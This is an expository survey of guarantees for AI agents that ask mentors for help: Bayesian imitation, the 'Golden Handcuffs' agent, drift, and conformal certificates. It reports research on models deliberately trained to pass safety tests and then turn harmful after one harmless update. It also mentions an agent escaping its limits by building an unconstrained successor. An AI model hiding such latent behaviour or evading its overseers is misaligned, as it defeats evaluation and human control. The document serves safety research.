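Let θₜ be the probability of asking on step t, and |A| the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that over an infinite run,

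E[Σₜ θₜ³] ≤ |A| × α⁻³ × (24/w + 12).

The cubes arise because the proof first limits the squared disagreement among the top candidates on steps where the mentor acts, then gains a third factor from θₜ, the probability that the mentor acts.

Because the sum is finite, the agent can't keep asking at a steady rate. If it asked on 1% of steps, it would add 1 to the sum every million steps, and the sum would grow without limit. But the bound allows infinitely many questions, as long as they become rarer. If θₜ were 1/√t, the cubes would add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of questions would be about 2,000 in the first million steps and 2 million in the first trillion.

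Cohen and colleagues illustrate the algorithm with a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. For each recommendation, the employee decides whether the restaurant should have lots of vegetarian options, a Michelin star, unfamiliar local specialities and an Instagrammable look. Each client wants each feature with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1, which the employee knows by intuition. With three possible probabilities for each of the 12 client-feature pairs, there are 3¹² = 531,441 possible models of the employee. A client quits when the recommendations so far make some other set of preferences more than 100 times as likely as the true one. A client quits immediately if a restaurant lacks a feature that the client always wants.

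The imitator had α = 10⁻¹⁴ and ran for 32,768 steps. Over 20 runs, it asked the employee an average of about 487 times per run, which is 1.5% of all steps, or about 4% of the steps on which a client wanted a recommendation. No client quit in any run. In one run, the imitator was still very cautious after 1,000 steps. For the second client, the leading model gave a certain combination of features a probability of 0.22, but a rival model gave it 0.11. The evidence already made the rival about four million times less likely than the leader, but the rival was still in the top set, so the imitator chose this combination on its own with a probability of only 0.11.

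The theorem's bound is far too loose to predict the 487 questions in the example. If all 531,441 models start with equal weight, the bound on the sum of cubes is about 2 × 10⁵⁰, but the sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 anyway. The example is evidence that the algorithm can work well on a small problem, while the theorem shows only that asking eventually becomes rare. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and don't know whether anyone can improve it.

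They also prove that the imitator is unlikely to cause an event that the mentor would almost never cause. This bound is just as loose. In the travel-agency example, it would be informative only for events that the employee would cause with a probability below about e^(−6×10¹⁹). The bound also requires that neither the environment nor the mentor reacts to who chose an action. A nurse who got out of practice because the robot rarely called her would violate this condition.

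### Golden Handcuffs

An imitator can't do much better than its mentor, so Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, return to an agent that seeks reward, but make it reluctant to do anything new. "Golden handcuffs" are benefits so generous that an employee doesn't dare to leave. The agent always receives rewards between 0 and 1, but its hypotheses also allow a reward of −L, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, it has little to gain from a novel scheme and much to lose.

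The agent's prior covers every environment that a computer program could simulate, and gives a weight of about 1/2ᵏ to one whose shortest description takes k bits. On most steps, the agent takes the action with the highest expected discounted reward. It hands control to a mentor in two cases:

- **Safety trigger.** If the expected value of the agent's best plan is −1 or lower, a mentor acts for that step.
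- **Random rollout.** On step t, with probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps.

The safety trigger can fire long after the agent has learned its ordinary work. For any event that has not yet happened, some hypotheses match all past experience but predict a reward of −L forever after the event. If these hypotheses have a combined probability of p, the expected value once the event happens is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. When L is a million, a probability of about two in a million lowers this limit to −1. The agent therefore avoids causing the event, and if it happens anyway, a mentor takes over.

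The probability of these hypotheses depends on the length of the shortest program that describes the event. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if this length is K bits and L is at least 2^(K+C), where C is a constant, the agent never causes the event before a mentor has. Each additional bit doubles the required L, so 10 more bits increase it about 1,000 times.

A red isolation sign appearing on ward 7 for the first time could set off the trigger, but the event has to show up in the agent's observations, actions or rewards. If the rule for ward 7 changes and none of these do, the change won't set off the trigger.

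Over an infinite run, the trigger fires on at most L/(1 − γ) × ln(1/w) steps in expectation, where w is the prior weight of the true environment. Simple descriptions are scarce, so most moments can't be novel in this sense. The limit is still about 7 billion steps when L is a million, γ is 0.99 and the true environment takes only 100 bits to describe. The theorem gives no information about when the trigger fires.

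The random rollouts let the agent learn good strategies from the mentors. They become less frequent but longer, and for γ = 0.99 they taper slowly:

| Step | Chance of starting a rollout | Length of rollout | Share of steps the mentor takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 115 steps | 93% |
| 1 million | 1% | 230 steps | 70% |
| 1 billion | 0.1% | 345 steps | 26% |
| 1 trillion | 0.01% | 461 steps | 4% |

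Near step one million, the agent acts alone for an average of 99 steps between rollouts, and the mentor then acts for 230. The mentor therefore takes 230/(230 + 99), or about 70%, of the steps, even if the safety trigger never fires. At one step per second, this share would take almost 32 years to fall to 26%. An agent that looks less far ahead needs less help, and with γ = 0.9 the mentor's share near step one million is 19%.

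In return, the agent performs at least about as well as its best mentor on almost all steps. The number of exceptions in the first T steps grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3). The mentor's share of steps goes to zero in the limit, as Ebtekar and Cohen claim, but over any realistic period mentors supervise the agent heavily. This takes a lot of their time, but it also means that a mentor would often be present when something changed.

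Ebtekar and Cohen describe several limitations. The agent can't distinguish good novelty from bad, so it may never achieve a result that its mentors couldn't. It might also build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop. And no computer can run the agent exactly, because its prior includes every computable environment.

A practical version would need a learned approximation, which brings back a dependence on past conditions. Suwandi (2026), in *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction*, shows that training does not constrain predictions for histories that never occurred in training. A planner tends to favor histories about which its model is too optimistic. Suwandi bounds the resulting error in expected return by the probability of entering poorly covered histories plus a term that grows with the square root of the training error. These errors are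 relative to the range of possible returns, which the handcuffs make very wide. With L at a million, an error of 1% of the range is about 10,000, while the safety trigger depends on whether the value is above or below −1. Suwandi derives a more cautious threshold that never misses a moment when the ideal agent would defer, but a counterexample shows that deferring at the same moments as the ideal agent doesn't guarantee avoiding the same events.

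### From stationarity to realizability

The pessimistic agent, the imitator and the Golden Handcuffs agent don't need a stationary environment or mentor. In the imitation paper, Cohen and colleagues write that "an environment and a policy may qualitatively change over time". This is possible because they define a policy as taking the whole history, including its length, as input. The nurse who switches rules in June therefore has a single policy that includes the date of the switch. If the robot's designer adds "rule 3 until June, then rule 8" to the ten unchanging rules, the proof covers the change.

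The proofs instead require realizability, so if the truth changes, one of the hypotheses must describe how. In the travel-agency example, none of the half a million models describes a client whose tastes change, so the guarantee wouldn't cover such a client.

Adding hypotheses about change weakens the imitator's bound. With ten rules and at most one change, on any of a million steps, there are about 90 million candidates, and allowing two changes raises that to about 400 trillion. The more candidates there are, the less prior weight w the true one can have, and the bound gets worse roughly with the fourth power of 1/w, because α has to be smaller than w.

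Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, raised a related problem in the Alignment Forum discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a post that presents the imitator. He imagined N candidates, only one of them correct, and N decisions that could each be catastrophic. On one decision, all the wrong candidates recommend the same disastrous action. On each of the others, a single wrong candidate predicts that the right action would be disastrous. The agent can't tell these decisions apart in advance, so it has to ask about all N.

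Cohen agreed that the number of questions could be that large and that the proved bound was worse. But he considered this case "pretty preposterous" in the real world, because most wrong candidates would make mistakes early and the agent would eliminate many at once.

Plausible hypotheses about the date of a change produce a similar pattern. Suppose the nurse has always followed rule 3, and the robot has a candidate for each date on which she might switch to rule 8. Each candidate agrees with her until its date arrives. At every step, one candidate predicts that she switches now, and the robot can refute it only by asking her. As long as these candidates are in the top set, the robot must ask whenever the two rules give different answers.

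The robot can eventually stop asking questions, because the prior weights add up to 1 and so must shrink for later dates. If the weight of a change on step s is about 1/s² and α is 10⁻¹⁴, candidates that put the change after about step ten million fall outside the top set. A change after that is still among the robot's hypotheses, but α/w is then greater than 1, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. A designer can protect against later changes by choosing a smaller α, but the robot will then ask questions constantly for longer.

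In the same discussion, Kosoy sketched a method that would ask far fewer questions. If harmful candidates have a total prior weight of at most ε and the true candidate has at least δ, the number of questions is roughly log(1/ε) + ε/δ. Christiano accepted this for mentors who never act at random, but thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ is 2¹⁰⁰ or more, which would mean more questions than anyone could answer in a lifetime.

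Researchers disagree about how demanding realizability is. Cohen and Hutter consider it innocuous if the hypotheses include every world-model that a program can approximate. *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* adds that an imitator doesn't have to fit the whole world into its hypotheses, because it "can just be bigger than the demonstrator that it's modeling". But a class that broad makes the posterior impossible to compute and gives the true hypothesis very little weight. Christiano guessed that the correct model of a human would start with a probability below 2^(−10¹⁴). Restricting the candidates to fast programs makes the imitator computable but may exclude the mentor's true policy.

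Cohen and colleagues acknowledge in the imitation paper that "in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible", because a computational model of a person will never match the person exactly. They think it plausible that the imitator would still be safe if the best available approximation of the mentor rarely caused bad events, but they leave the proof to future work.

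## What drift does once the questions have stopped

The imitator's guarantee allows only changes that one of its hypotheses describes. If a nurse revises her rules a little every week, in no particular pattern, usually none of the hypotheses will describe what she does. Learning theorists have studied this kind of gradual change since the early 1990s, and have worked out how many mistakes it causes and how many correct answers a learner needs to keep up with it. An agent that has nearly stopped asking questions doesn't get that many answers.

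### Mistakes under constant drift

The **drift rate**, written Δ, is the chance that the correct answer to a random input changes in one step. If 2 out of 1,000 equally common situations get a new correct answer overnight, the drift rate is 0.002 per night. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) summarises the older results and adds new ones. In its model, the inputs come independently from one fixed distribution, so only the correct answers drift, and the changes don't depend on what the learner does.

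On each step, the learner predicts the answer and then sees the correct one. It has to decide how many past answers to use. If it uses only the last m, its error from having too little data is about d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the possible rules. But the oldest of those answers is m steps out of date, and the probability that it is now wrong can be as high as mΔ. The two errors are equal when m = √(d/Δ), which makes the total error on the order of √(dΔ).

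Suppose the hospital robot adds up ten weighted measurements, such as crowding and speed, and waits if the total is positive. This kind of rule is a **linear separator**, and here d = 10. If Δ is one in a million, the robot should use about the last 3,200 answers. Its error is about 0.3%, or some 3,200 mistakes per million decisions. If one mistake in 1,000 is fatal, the chance of surviving them all is about e^(−3.2), or 4%. The following table ignores constants and logarithms:

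| Drift rate per step | Past answers to use | Mistakes per million decisions | Chance of surviving them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 316 | 31,600 | about 2 in 100 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | 3,160 | 3,160 | 4% |
| 1 in 100 million | 31,600 | 316 | 73% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 316,000 | 32 | 97% |

Because of the square root, drift that is 100 times slower causes only ten times fewer mistakes. Slow drift can also be hard to see. In the second row, the correct answer to a typical input changes about once in a million steps.

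A cleverer learner can't do much better. Helmbold and Long, who began this line of research, proved that for any algorithm and any step, some sequence of changes makes the error on that step larger than √(dΔ)/7.4, which is about 0.04% in the robot's case. The result applies to linear separators, and to a learner that sees every correct answer.

The situation is worse if the mentor doesn't follow any of the rules the learner considers. The unavoidable extra error is then on the order of the cube root of dΔ, as Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise*. For the robot, that is about 2.2%. They also studied a mentor who follows a rule in the class but sometimes slips at random. In principle, a learner can still keep the extra error near √(dΔ), but they give evidence that no fast algorithm can do this and that the error of fast algorithms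 must grow with the cube root of Δ. For Δ = one in a million, the square root is 0.001 and the cube root is 0.01. Their evidence depends on a conjecture about which problems are hard for a broad class of algorithms.

A learner's good record can also hide the problem. *Finite sample learning of moving targets* (2024) points out that a learner with few samples may have made few errors on them but be much less accurate on the next one, because the target has moved. The faster the target moves, the more samples the learner needs before its record is a useful guide to its accuracy on the next sample.

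### When mistakes can become rare

The guarantees for agents that ask for help are that the average loss goes to zero. Under drift, whether this holds depends on the total drift, the sum of the drift rates over all steps. Hanneke and colleagues prove that, for linear separators in two dimensions, an algorithm can guarantee a sublinear number of mistakes if and only if the total drift is sublinear.

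An example shows why constant drift rules this out. A line through the centre of a circle separates "wait" from "go". Before each step, an adversary tosses a coin to decide whether to turn the line slightly clockwise or anticlockwise. The learner cannot tell the result of the toss from what it has seen so far, so its chance of a mistake is at least Δ on every step. Over T steps, it makes at least ΔT mistakes on average, so its expected number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to T.

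By contrast, a single change adds at most 1 to the total drift, however large it is. For a learner that keeps up with constant drift, each abrupt jump causes on the order of √(d/Δ) additional mistakes, or about 3,200 for the robot. So a new rule for ward 7 wouldn't stop the average from going to zero, as long as the learner keeps receiving correct answers.

### The price in questions

Hanneke and colleagues also consider a learner that decides when to ask for the correct answer. For linear separators with evenly spread inputs, their algorithm keeps the error near √(dΔ) and asks on about that same share of steps, up to logarithmic factors. It works in batches of about √(d/Δ) steps and learns the rule afresh in each one. Near the end of a batch, it asks only about inputs close to its current dividing line, where the answer is in doubt. It therefore needs only about d answers per batch, again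 up to logarithmic factors, so the share of steps on which it asks is about d/√(d/Δ) = √(dΔ).

For the robot, this is a query rate of 0.3% before counting logarithms and constants. The logarithms alone multiply it by about 39, to about 12%. Whatever the constants, the rate doesn't fall as the learner gains experience.

A more general algorithm in the same paper requests an answer whenever its remaining candidates disagree, much like the Bayesian imitator. It can follow a drifting rule because it restores all discarded candidates at the start of every batch. Both algorithms need the drift rate in advance. A method by Hanneke and colleagues handles unknown drift rates, but it needs the correct answer on every step.

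If the learner stops asking when its rule is perfect and the line keeps turning the same way, its error after g steps is gΔ. With Δ at one in a million, its error reaches 0.3% after about 3,200 steps, the same as that of a learner that keeps asking. After 100,000 steps, it is wrong 10% of the time and has made about 5,000 mistakes. If one mistake in 1,000 is fatal, its chance of surviving that many is 0.7%. After a million steps, the line has made a half turn and every answer is wrong.

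Drift that keeps reversing does far less damage. If a coin toss decides the direction of each turn, most turns cancel out, and the typical error after a million steps is about 0.1%. An agent that has stopped asking can therefore cope with a mentor who wavers around a settled view, but not with one whose changes accumulate.

### A client whose taste changes

In Cohen and colleagues' travel-agency example, the clients' tastes never change. The following calculation, which isn't in their paper, uses their algorithm and their rules for when a client quits, but allows one client's taste to change.

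A candidate that leads another by b bits of evidence is 2ᵇ times as probable. With α = 10⁻¹⁴, a candidate leaves the top set once it is more than about 46.5 bits behind. Suppose a client wants a feature with probability 1/3, while a rival model puts the probability at 2/3. The correct model gains one bit on its rival each time the employee leaves the feature out and loses one bit each time she includes it. It gains 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3 bit per answer on average, so the rival drops out after about 140 answers. This roughly agrees with the experiment, which had 487 questions for three clients, or about 162 each. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leads for the four features of the most frequent client were 44, 50, 78 and 46 bits.

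Once the last of these rivals is gone, all the models in the top set agree about this client. The imitator's chance of asking about her is then exactly zero, and because it learns only from the employee's choices, its posterior for her stops changing. Answers about the other two clients don't update it, because the models treat each client's tastes separately.

Suppose the client starts to want the feature with probability 2/3 instead of 1/3. The employee would notice and keep her as a client. The imitator asks no questions and still includes the feature a third of the time. The client quits when the evidence against her own preferences passes a factor of 100, or about 6.6 bits. If she counted every recommendation she had ever received, the old ones would make her quit at once, so we count only those made after the change. Each one gives her 1/3 bit of evidence on average, so she leaves after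 about 20 of them. The most frequent client needs a recommendation on one step in four, so she leaves after about 80 steps.

A bigger change has a faster effect. If the client starts to insist on the feature every time, she quits at the first recommendation without it, after 1.5 recommendations on average. Her quitting wouldn't prompt a question either, because the models describe only how the employee responds to requests.

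Turning supervision back on might not save the client, because the more evidence the imitator has collected about the old taste, the longer it takes to detect the new one. Suppose that from the moment the taste changes, someone shows the imitator what the employee would have recommended each time. A feature's lead of 78 bits has to fall by 32 bits before the rival is back in the top set. At 1/3 bit per answer, this takes about 96 recommendations, almost five times as many as the client will tolerate. A feature whose lead froze at 47 bits would need only about three.

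Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent has other ways to find out. Its rewards would presumably fall when a client left, and mentors still take over at random moments.

### Answers with an expiry date

The agent of Plaut and colleagues keeps asking random questions at the same rate until the end of its run. This might seem to protect it, but its old answers get in the way too. Consider again a run of a million steps in two dimensions, where it asks a random question on 10% of steps. Suppose 1% of steps take place at the door of ward 7, and the nurse's rule changes from "go in" to "hand over outside" halfway through. (Plaut and colleagues exclude such a change, so this only illustrates what their algorithm would do outside its assumptions.)

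By the halfway point, the robot has asked about 500 random questions at this door. Every answer has counted against the candidate policies that will be right from now on. Cancelling those answers takes about 500 new ones, which at the same rate of asking means the rest of the run. The distance test doesn't help, because the robot has a stored "go in" from the same door. So it enters the isolation ward on nearly all of the remaining 5,000 visits. It goes in even when it asks, because in a familiar situation it chooses its action before it gets the answer.

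One possible repair is to make time part of the description of each situation, so that old answers gradually become less similar to the present. Suppose each step adds 0.000001 to the distance and the threshold ε is 0.01. A stored answer then expires after 10,000 steps, even if the robot is back in exactly the same place. If one answer covers one region of similar situations, and the robot regularly uses 100 regions, it has to ask about 100 questions every 10,000 steps. This is a permanent query rate of 1%. In general, the rate is

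(regions in use) × (distance added per step) / ε.

This can require many questions. In two dimensions, with ε at 0.01, there may be 10,000 regions, and a robot that used all of them would have to ask on almost every step. With the published threshold for a trillion steps, 0.0001, answers would expire after 100 steps. The total number of questions no longer grows sublinearly, because the robot's answers keep expiring even when it stands still.

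Expiry dates on answers suit gradual change better than sudden change. The new rule for ward 7 takes effect overnight, so an answer from the evening before would still count as almost fresh the next morning. To catch the change, the designers would have to put a large distance between those two time steps, which requires knowing the date. If they put a large distance between all steps, the robot would ask constantly.

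Even for gradual change, the repair fixes only half of the algorithm. The proof also limits the number of mistakes, but only for a class of policies with finite dimension. The corridor rules have a VC dimension of 1 only while the cut-off for waiting stays fixed. If the cut-off can move slightly on each step, it can move back and forth across 50% and so produce any sequence of answers for a corridor that is always exactly half full. The VC dimension then grows with the length of the run. The distance test would still limit the risk of each mistake, but the theorem would no longer limit how many the robot makes.

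### Learning how the mentor changes

One reply is to add candidates that describe the mentor's changes, as the imitator's theorem allows. This works if the changes follow a pattern that the agent can learn. If a nurse has one rule for winter and another for summer, the agent can predict the next switch after a few seasons. A mentor who changes less and less is also manageable. *On-Policy Robot Imitation Learning from a Converging Supervisor* (2019) analyses a robot whose supervisor changes during training but gradually settles. It measures the robot against the final version of the supervisor, even though the robot learned from earlier ones.

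The extra computation doesn't have to be prohibitive either. *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012) averages the predictions from a large class of ways to cut a sequence into stationary segments, and the additional time and memory grow only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. But this method relies on observing the sequence it predicts, while the imitator observes the mentor's choices only when it asks.

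The main drawback is therefore the number of questions, which can be large. If we add candidates to the travel agency example in which one taste switches once between 1/3 and 2/3, at any of the 32,768 steps, the imitator asks about 4,000 questions for the most frequent client alone, compared with 487 for all three clients before. This client wants the four features with probabilities of 1/3, 2/3, 1/3 and 2/3. At every step, under some of the new candidates, one of these tastes has just switched. For 15 of the 16 possible recommendations, one such switch would halve the probability. The imitator's own probabilities therefore add up to only about 51%, and it asks about the other 49% of this client's recommendations.

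If the designer also allows for a taste that switches to "always", the figure rises to 98%. Any recommendation that lacks a feature is then impossible according to some candidate, so the imitator never makes it without asking. This holds even though such a switch is very unlikely, as long as the candidate that predicts it stays in the top set.

If switches can occur only between 1/3 and 2/3, there are about 140 billion candidates. If they start with equal weights, the chance that the true one ever drops out of the top set is at most 0.14%, and the questions then extend the guarantee to the client's change of taste. But the employee has to make about half of this client's recommendations herself for as long as a switch remains possible.

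Some theorems seem to give much stronger guarantees. According to *Adversarial Rewards in Universal Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2023), a learner that gets full feedback on every step can cope with arbitrary responses, even adversarial ones, as generally as with well-behaved ones. But besides requiring constant feedback, such results usually compare the learner with fixed policies. Suppose the nurse follows rule 3 for the first half of a million steps and rule 8 for the second half, and the two rules differ in 10% of situations. Either rule, used throughout, is wrong on 5% of steps, or 50,000 times. A learner that makes the same number of mistakes has no regret by this standard.

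If the mentor may change in any way, adding candidates doesn't help. Plaut and colleagues note that when an adversary picks the correct action at random on each step, no learner can do better than guessing. To cover such a mentor, the list of candidates would have to include every possible sequence of answers. With two actions and ten steps, there are 1,024 sequences. Each answer eliminates half of the remaining sequences, but those left are always evenly split between the two actions for the next step, so the agent never learns enough to skip a question. After nine answers, for example, two sequences remain, and they differ on the tenth.

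A prior that favours simple sequences would break the tie. After nine answers of "wait", the agent would expect a tenth and could stop asking. It would then be relying on the mentor to change only according to a simple, fixed law. If the hospital adopted a new infection-control policy for reasons the robot couldn't observe, the change would look arbitrary to the robot.

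## Certificates based on tests before release

A developer can also collect all the correct answers it needs before release, compute a guarantee from them, and then let the system run without a mentor. Supervision then ends at release instead of declining gradually. Researchers often call this kind of guarantee a certificate. It holds only if the cases after release resemble the test cases and the system doesn't change after testing.

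### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction computes such a certificate for any predictive model, regardless of how the model works inside. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) describes the usual version. Suppose the hospital robot predicts how long each delivery will take, and the staff want a margin of error wide enough for 90% of deliveries.

1. The developers set aside cases that the model did not learn from, such as 99 past deliveries.
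2. They give each case a score for how wrong the model was. Here, the score is the difference in minutes between the predicted and the actual time.
3. They choose as the threshold the smallest score that at least 90% of the scores do not exceed. With 99 deliveries, this is the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 3 minutes.
4. For each new delivery, the robot reports every time within the threshold. If it predicts 12 minutes, it reports "9 to 15 minutes".

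The reported range then contains the actual time with a probability of 90%, provided that the old and new deliveries are **exchangeable**, meaning that every order of the 100 deliveries is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, and it is within the threshold if it is among the 90 smallest. I.i.d. data are always exchangeable. The guarantee holds even if the model is bad, but the margin is then wider.

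The same method works for a language model that answers multiple-choice questions. The score can be 1 minus the probability the model gives the correct answer, and the output is a list of every answer with a high enough probability. A system might act when the list contains one answer and call a person when it contains several.

### When the new cases are different

Coverage is the share of cases in which the reported range or list contains the correct answer. Suppose nine in ten deliveries go through quiet corridors, where a margin of 3 minutes covers 95% of them, and one in ten goes through crowded corridors, where it covers only 45%. Total coverage is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45% = 90%, as promised. If half of all deliveries go through crowded corridors in winter, coverage falls to 70%, even though the robot's predictions are as accurate as before in each kind of corridor. Even before winter,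 the 90% was an average over all deliveries and overstated the coverage for a nurse waiting at the end of a crowded corridor.

Developers can repair the certificate if they know the new mix. They give each past delivery through a crowded corridor a weight of 5 and each one through a quiet corridor a weight of about 0.56, then recompute the threshold. As Gibbs and Candès explain, this requires an accurate estimate of how much more common each input has become, and it works only for covariate shift, where the correct responses stay the same. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts the idea to text by measuring how similar prompts are in meaning. On MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, its method had consistently better coverage under shift than the standard method. Reweighting costs little because developers need to collect new prompts but not new answers.

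A model's behaviour can also shift while the questions stay the same. In *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction*, Hu and Su (2026) set a threshold for 90% coverage using questions that four open language models had answered alone. When the models also saw messages in which other models all gave the same wrong answer, coverage fell to 74%. Reweighting the questions can't help, because they are the same in both cases.

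Certificates for an agent's actions are even more fragile, because each action can change the situation for the next one. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), which studies safety filters for agents that use tools, treats exchangeability as an assumption about each step and warns that drift within a single task can break it. Rare dangers are also hard to certify against, because the method needs examples of the violation. With 99 examples, a filter must block everything to guarantee that it misses fewer than about 1% of violations.

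### Correcting the threshold after every step

Gibbs and Candès respond to shift with **adaptive conformal inference**, which keeps adjusting the threshold after release. Let α be the error rate that the developers want, such as 0.1, and αₜ the setting that the system uses on step t. A lower setting gives a wider range. Let errₜ be 1 if the correct answer fell outside the range and 0 if it did not. The update rule is

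αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ × (α − errₜ),

where γ is a small step size, 0.005 in their experiments. From a setting of 0.1, an error lowers the setting to 0.0955 and a success raises it to 0.1005, so nine successes cancel one error. When winter comes and the robot is wrong about 30% of deliveries, the setting falls by an average of 0.001 per delivery at first. If the right setting for winter is 0.02, the robot needs at least 80 deliveries or so to reach it.

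For any sequence of cases, with no assumption about how they arise, Gibbs and Candès prove that

|(err₁ + … + err_T)/T − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ) / (γT).

The proof starts from the case where the setting is below zero. The range then includes every possible answer, so the next step can't be an error and the setting rises again. The setting therefore never falls below −γ. Errors above the target rate lower the setting, so this limit also restricts how many of them there can be. With the numbers above, the robot's errors can exceed 10% of its deliveries by at most 0.105/0.005 = 21, which allows at most 121 errors in the first 1,000 deliveries and 1,021 in the first 10,000.

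Gibbs and Candès tested the method on the daily volatility of share prices, with a target of 90% coverage. They compared it with a version that also learned from the last 1,250 trading days but kept its setting fixed. For the US mortgage company Fannie Mae, the fixed version failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive version's coverage stayed about as close to 90% as random variation allows. They examined 12 stocks and displayed four on which the fixed version clearly failed. The adaptive version did well on all 12.

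The guarantee concerns only the long-run average, so the robot could still be wrong about its first 23 deliveries in a row. A useless model can also satisfy the bound by often reporting that a delivery will take "any amount of time". Gibbs and Candès also have a result about accuracy over shorter periods, but it requires knowing the size of the shift, among other things. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) removes that requirement and two others, and concedes that none of the three is reasonable in practice.

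Adaptive conformal inference does not assume stationarity, but it needs permanent feedback. Every update uses errₜ, so the system must learn after each step whether it was wrong. If it predicts a delivery time or a share price, it can observe the outcome directly. The robot, however, would have to ask the nurse on every visit whether it was right to enter ward 7. If the feedback stops, the setting stops changing, and the certificate again depends on the world staying the same.

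### A limit that holds at every moment

*Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) describes a hypothetical hospital whose contract allows at most 5% of the answers its language model releases to fail a check. This limit must hold at all times, not just on average. The check is a fixed program, called the verifier, which might look for wrong doses. The system releases an answer only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, and the certificate has to show that this threshold is safe.

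Their method is like betting that a threshold is safe, starting with 1 unit of capital. With an error limit of 5% and a suitable bet size, each correct answer increases the capital by 2.5%, and each error reduces it by 47.5%. If the true error rate is 5% or more, the capital does not grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 100 units is at most 1%, however often the hospital checks the results. Reaching 100, for example after 187 correct answers in a row, is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe.

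Capital from a good month carries over into a bad one. The theorem therefore assumes a limit on how much conditions drift within a period, and one version of the method restarts the bets at fixed intervals. The method still assumes some stationarity, and it also needs constant feedback.

Khosravi and Huo tested ten methods on 16 artificial shifts, which they made by reordering medical and mathematical questions according to the model's confidence. They ran each shift ten times. The table below gives their results for six of the methods. The first three are conformal methods that fix their threshold before release.

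| Method | Uses feedback after release | Shifts with no answers released | Shifts with the limit exceeded | Runs with the limit exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | No | 9 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 36 of 160 |
| Learn then Test | No | 10 of 16 | 4 of 16 | 40 of 160 |
| Conformal factuality | No | 8 of 16 | 7 of 16 | 51 of 160 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | Yes | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 135 of 160 |
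| Conformal Selective Acting | Yes | 9 of 16 | 0 of 16 | 0 of 160 |
| Release everything | No | 0 of 16 | 16 of 16 | 160 of 160 |

The methods without feedback mostly avoided errors by releasing nothing. When they did release answers, they exceeded the limit in 4 of 7, 4 of 6 and 7 of 8 shifts. Adaptive conformal inference also failed, but the test counted even a temporary breach of the limit as a failure, which is stricter than what its theorem guarantees. The new method never exceeded the limit. However, it released nothing in nine of the shifts, although the paper's abstract describes it as releasing answers in every setting.

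It did better in live tests with models that kept learning between rounds. It released at least half of the answers in all five settings and stayed within the error limit in all 100 runs, though the limits were loose, ranging from 15% to 40%. The guarantee covers only the harms that the verifier checks for.

### An update can undo a test result

Even if the world stays the same, developers keep changing their models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as training a model, freezing it, evaluating it and releasing it. If a model instead kept learning from its users after release, its evaluation would immediately start to go out of date. For example, a coding assistant might learn that users who object to a refusal usually have a legitimate purpose, and gradually stop refusing.

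*Hair-Trigger Alignment* (Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that no amount of black-box testing, which looks only at a model's outputs, can establish that the model will remain safe after a small, harmless update. In the paper, a model is aligned if it never gives any of the answers on a forbidden list, and robustly aligned if this remains true after a single training step on a given set of data.

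A model that multiplies its input by two weights illustrates why testing outputs isn't enough. The weights 1 and 1 give the same output for every input as the weights 10 and 0.1, so no test of outputs can distinguish the two versions. Suppose a developer then trains both to output 2 instead of 1 when the input is 1. One ordinary training step changes each weight in proportion to the other weight's value. With a step size of 0.1, the first version's weights become 1.1 and 1.1, and its output rises to 1.21. The second version's weights become 10.01 and 1.1, and its output rises to 11.01.

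Bakman and colleagues do the same with whole layers of a neural network. They multiply one layer by a matrix A and the next by the inverse of A, so the outputs stay exactly the same but the effect of training changes. If the network has enough spare neurons, they can choose A so that one training step on the update data makes the network give a forbidden answer, even if the data are unrelated to it. The number of forbidden answers they can hide this way grows in proportion to the number of spare parameters.

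They also trained two language models, Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B, to behave well at first and badly after one step on 32 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. They then tried updates with other data. The following table gives the percentage of safe responses to AdvBench, a set of harmful requests:

| Model | Before update | Same Alpaca examples | Other Alpaca examples | Dolly (general instructions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
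|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 9.4 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Original Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 85.1 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 23.2 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile Mistral seemed safer than the original, so a buyer who relied on this test would have chosen the fragile one. The damage extended beyond harmful requests. The fragile Llama's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 55% to 6% because it began to give dishonest answers, and its score for revealing supposedly forgotten private information rose from 0% to 100%.

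Bakman and colleagues deliberately trained models to be fragile, and they do not claim that ordinary training produces anything like them. The original models barely changed on most tests after one step. The theorem doesn't apply to a tester who can inspect the weights or who tests the model again after the update. It rules out a certificate that covers future updates based on past answers alone.

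### Ordinary updates

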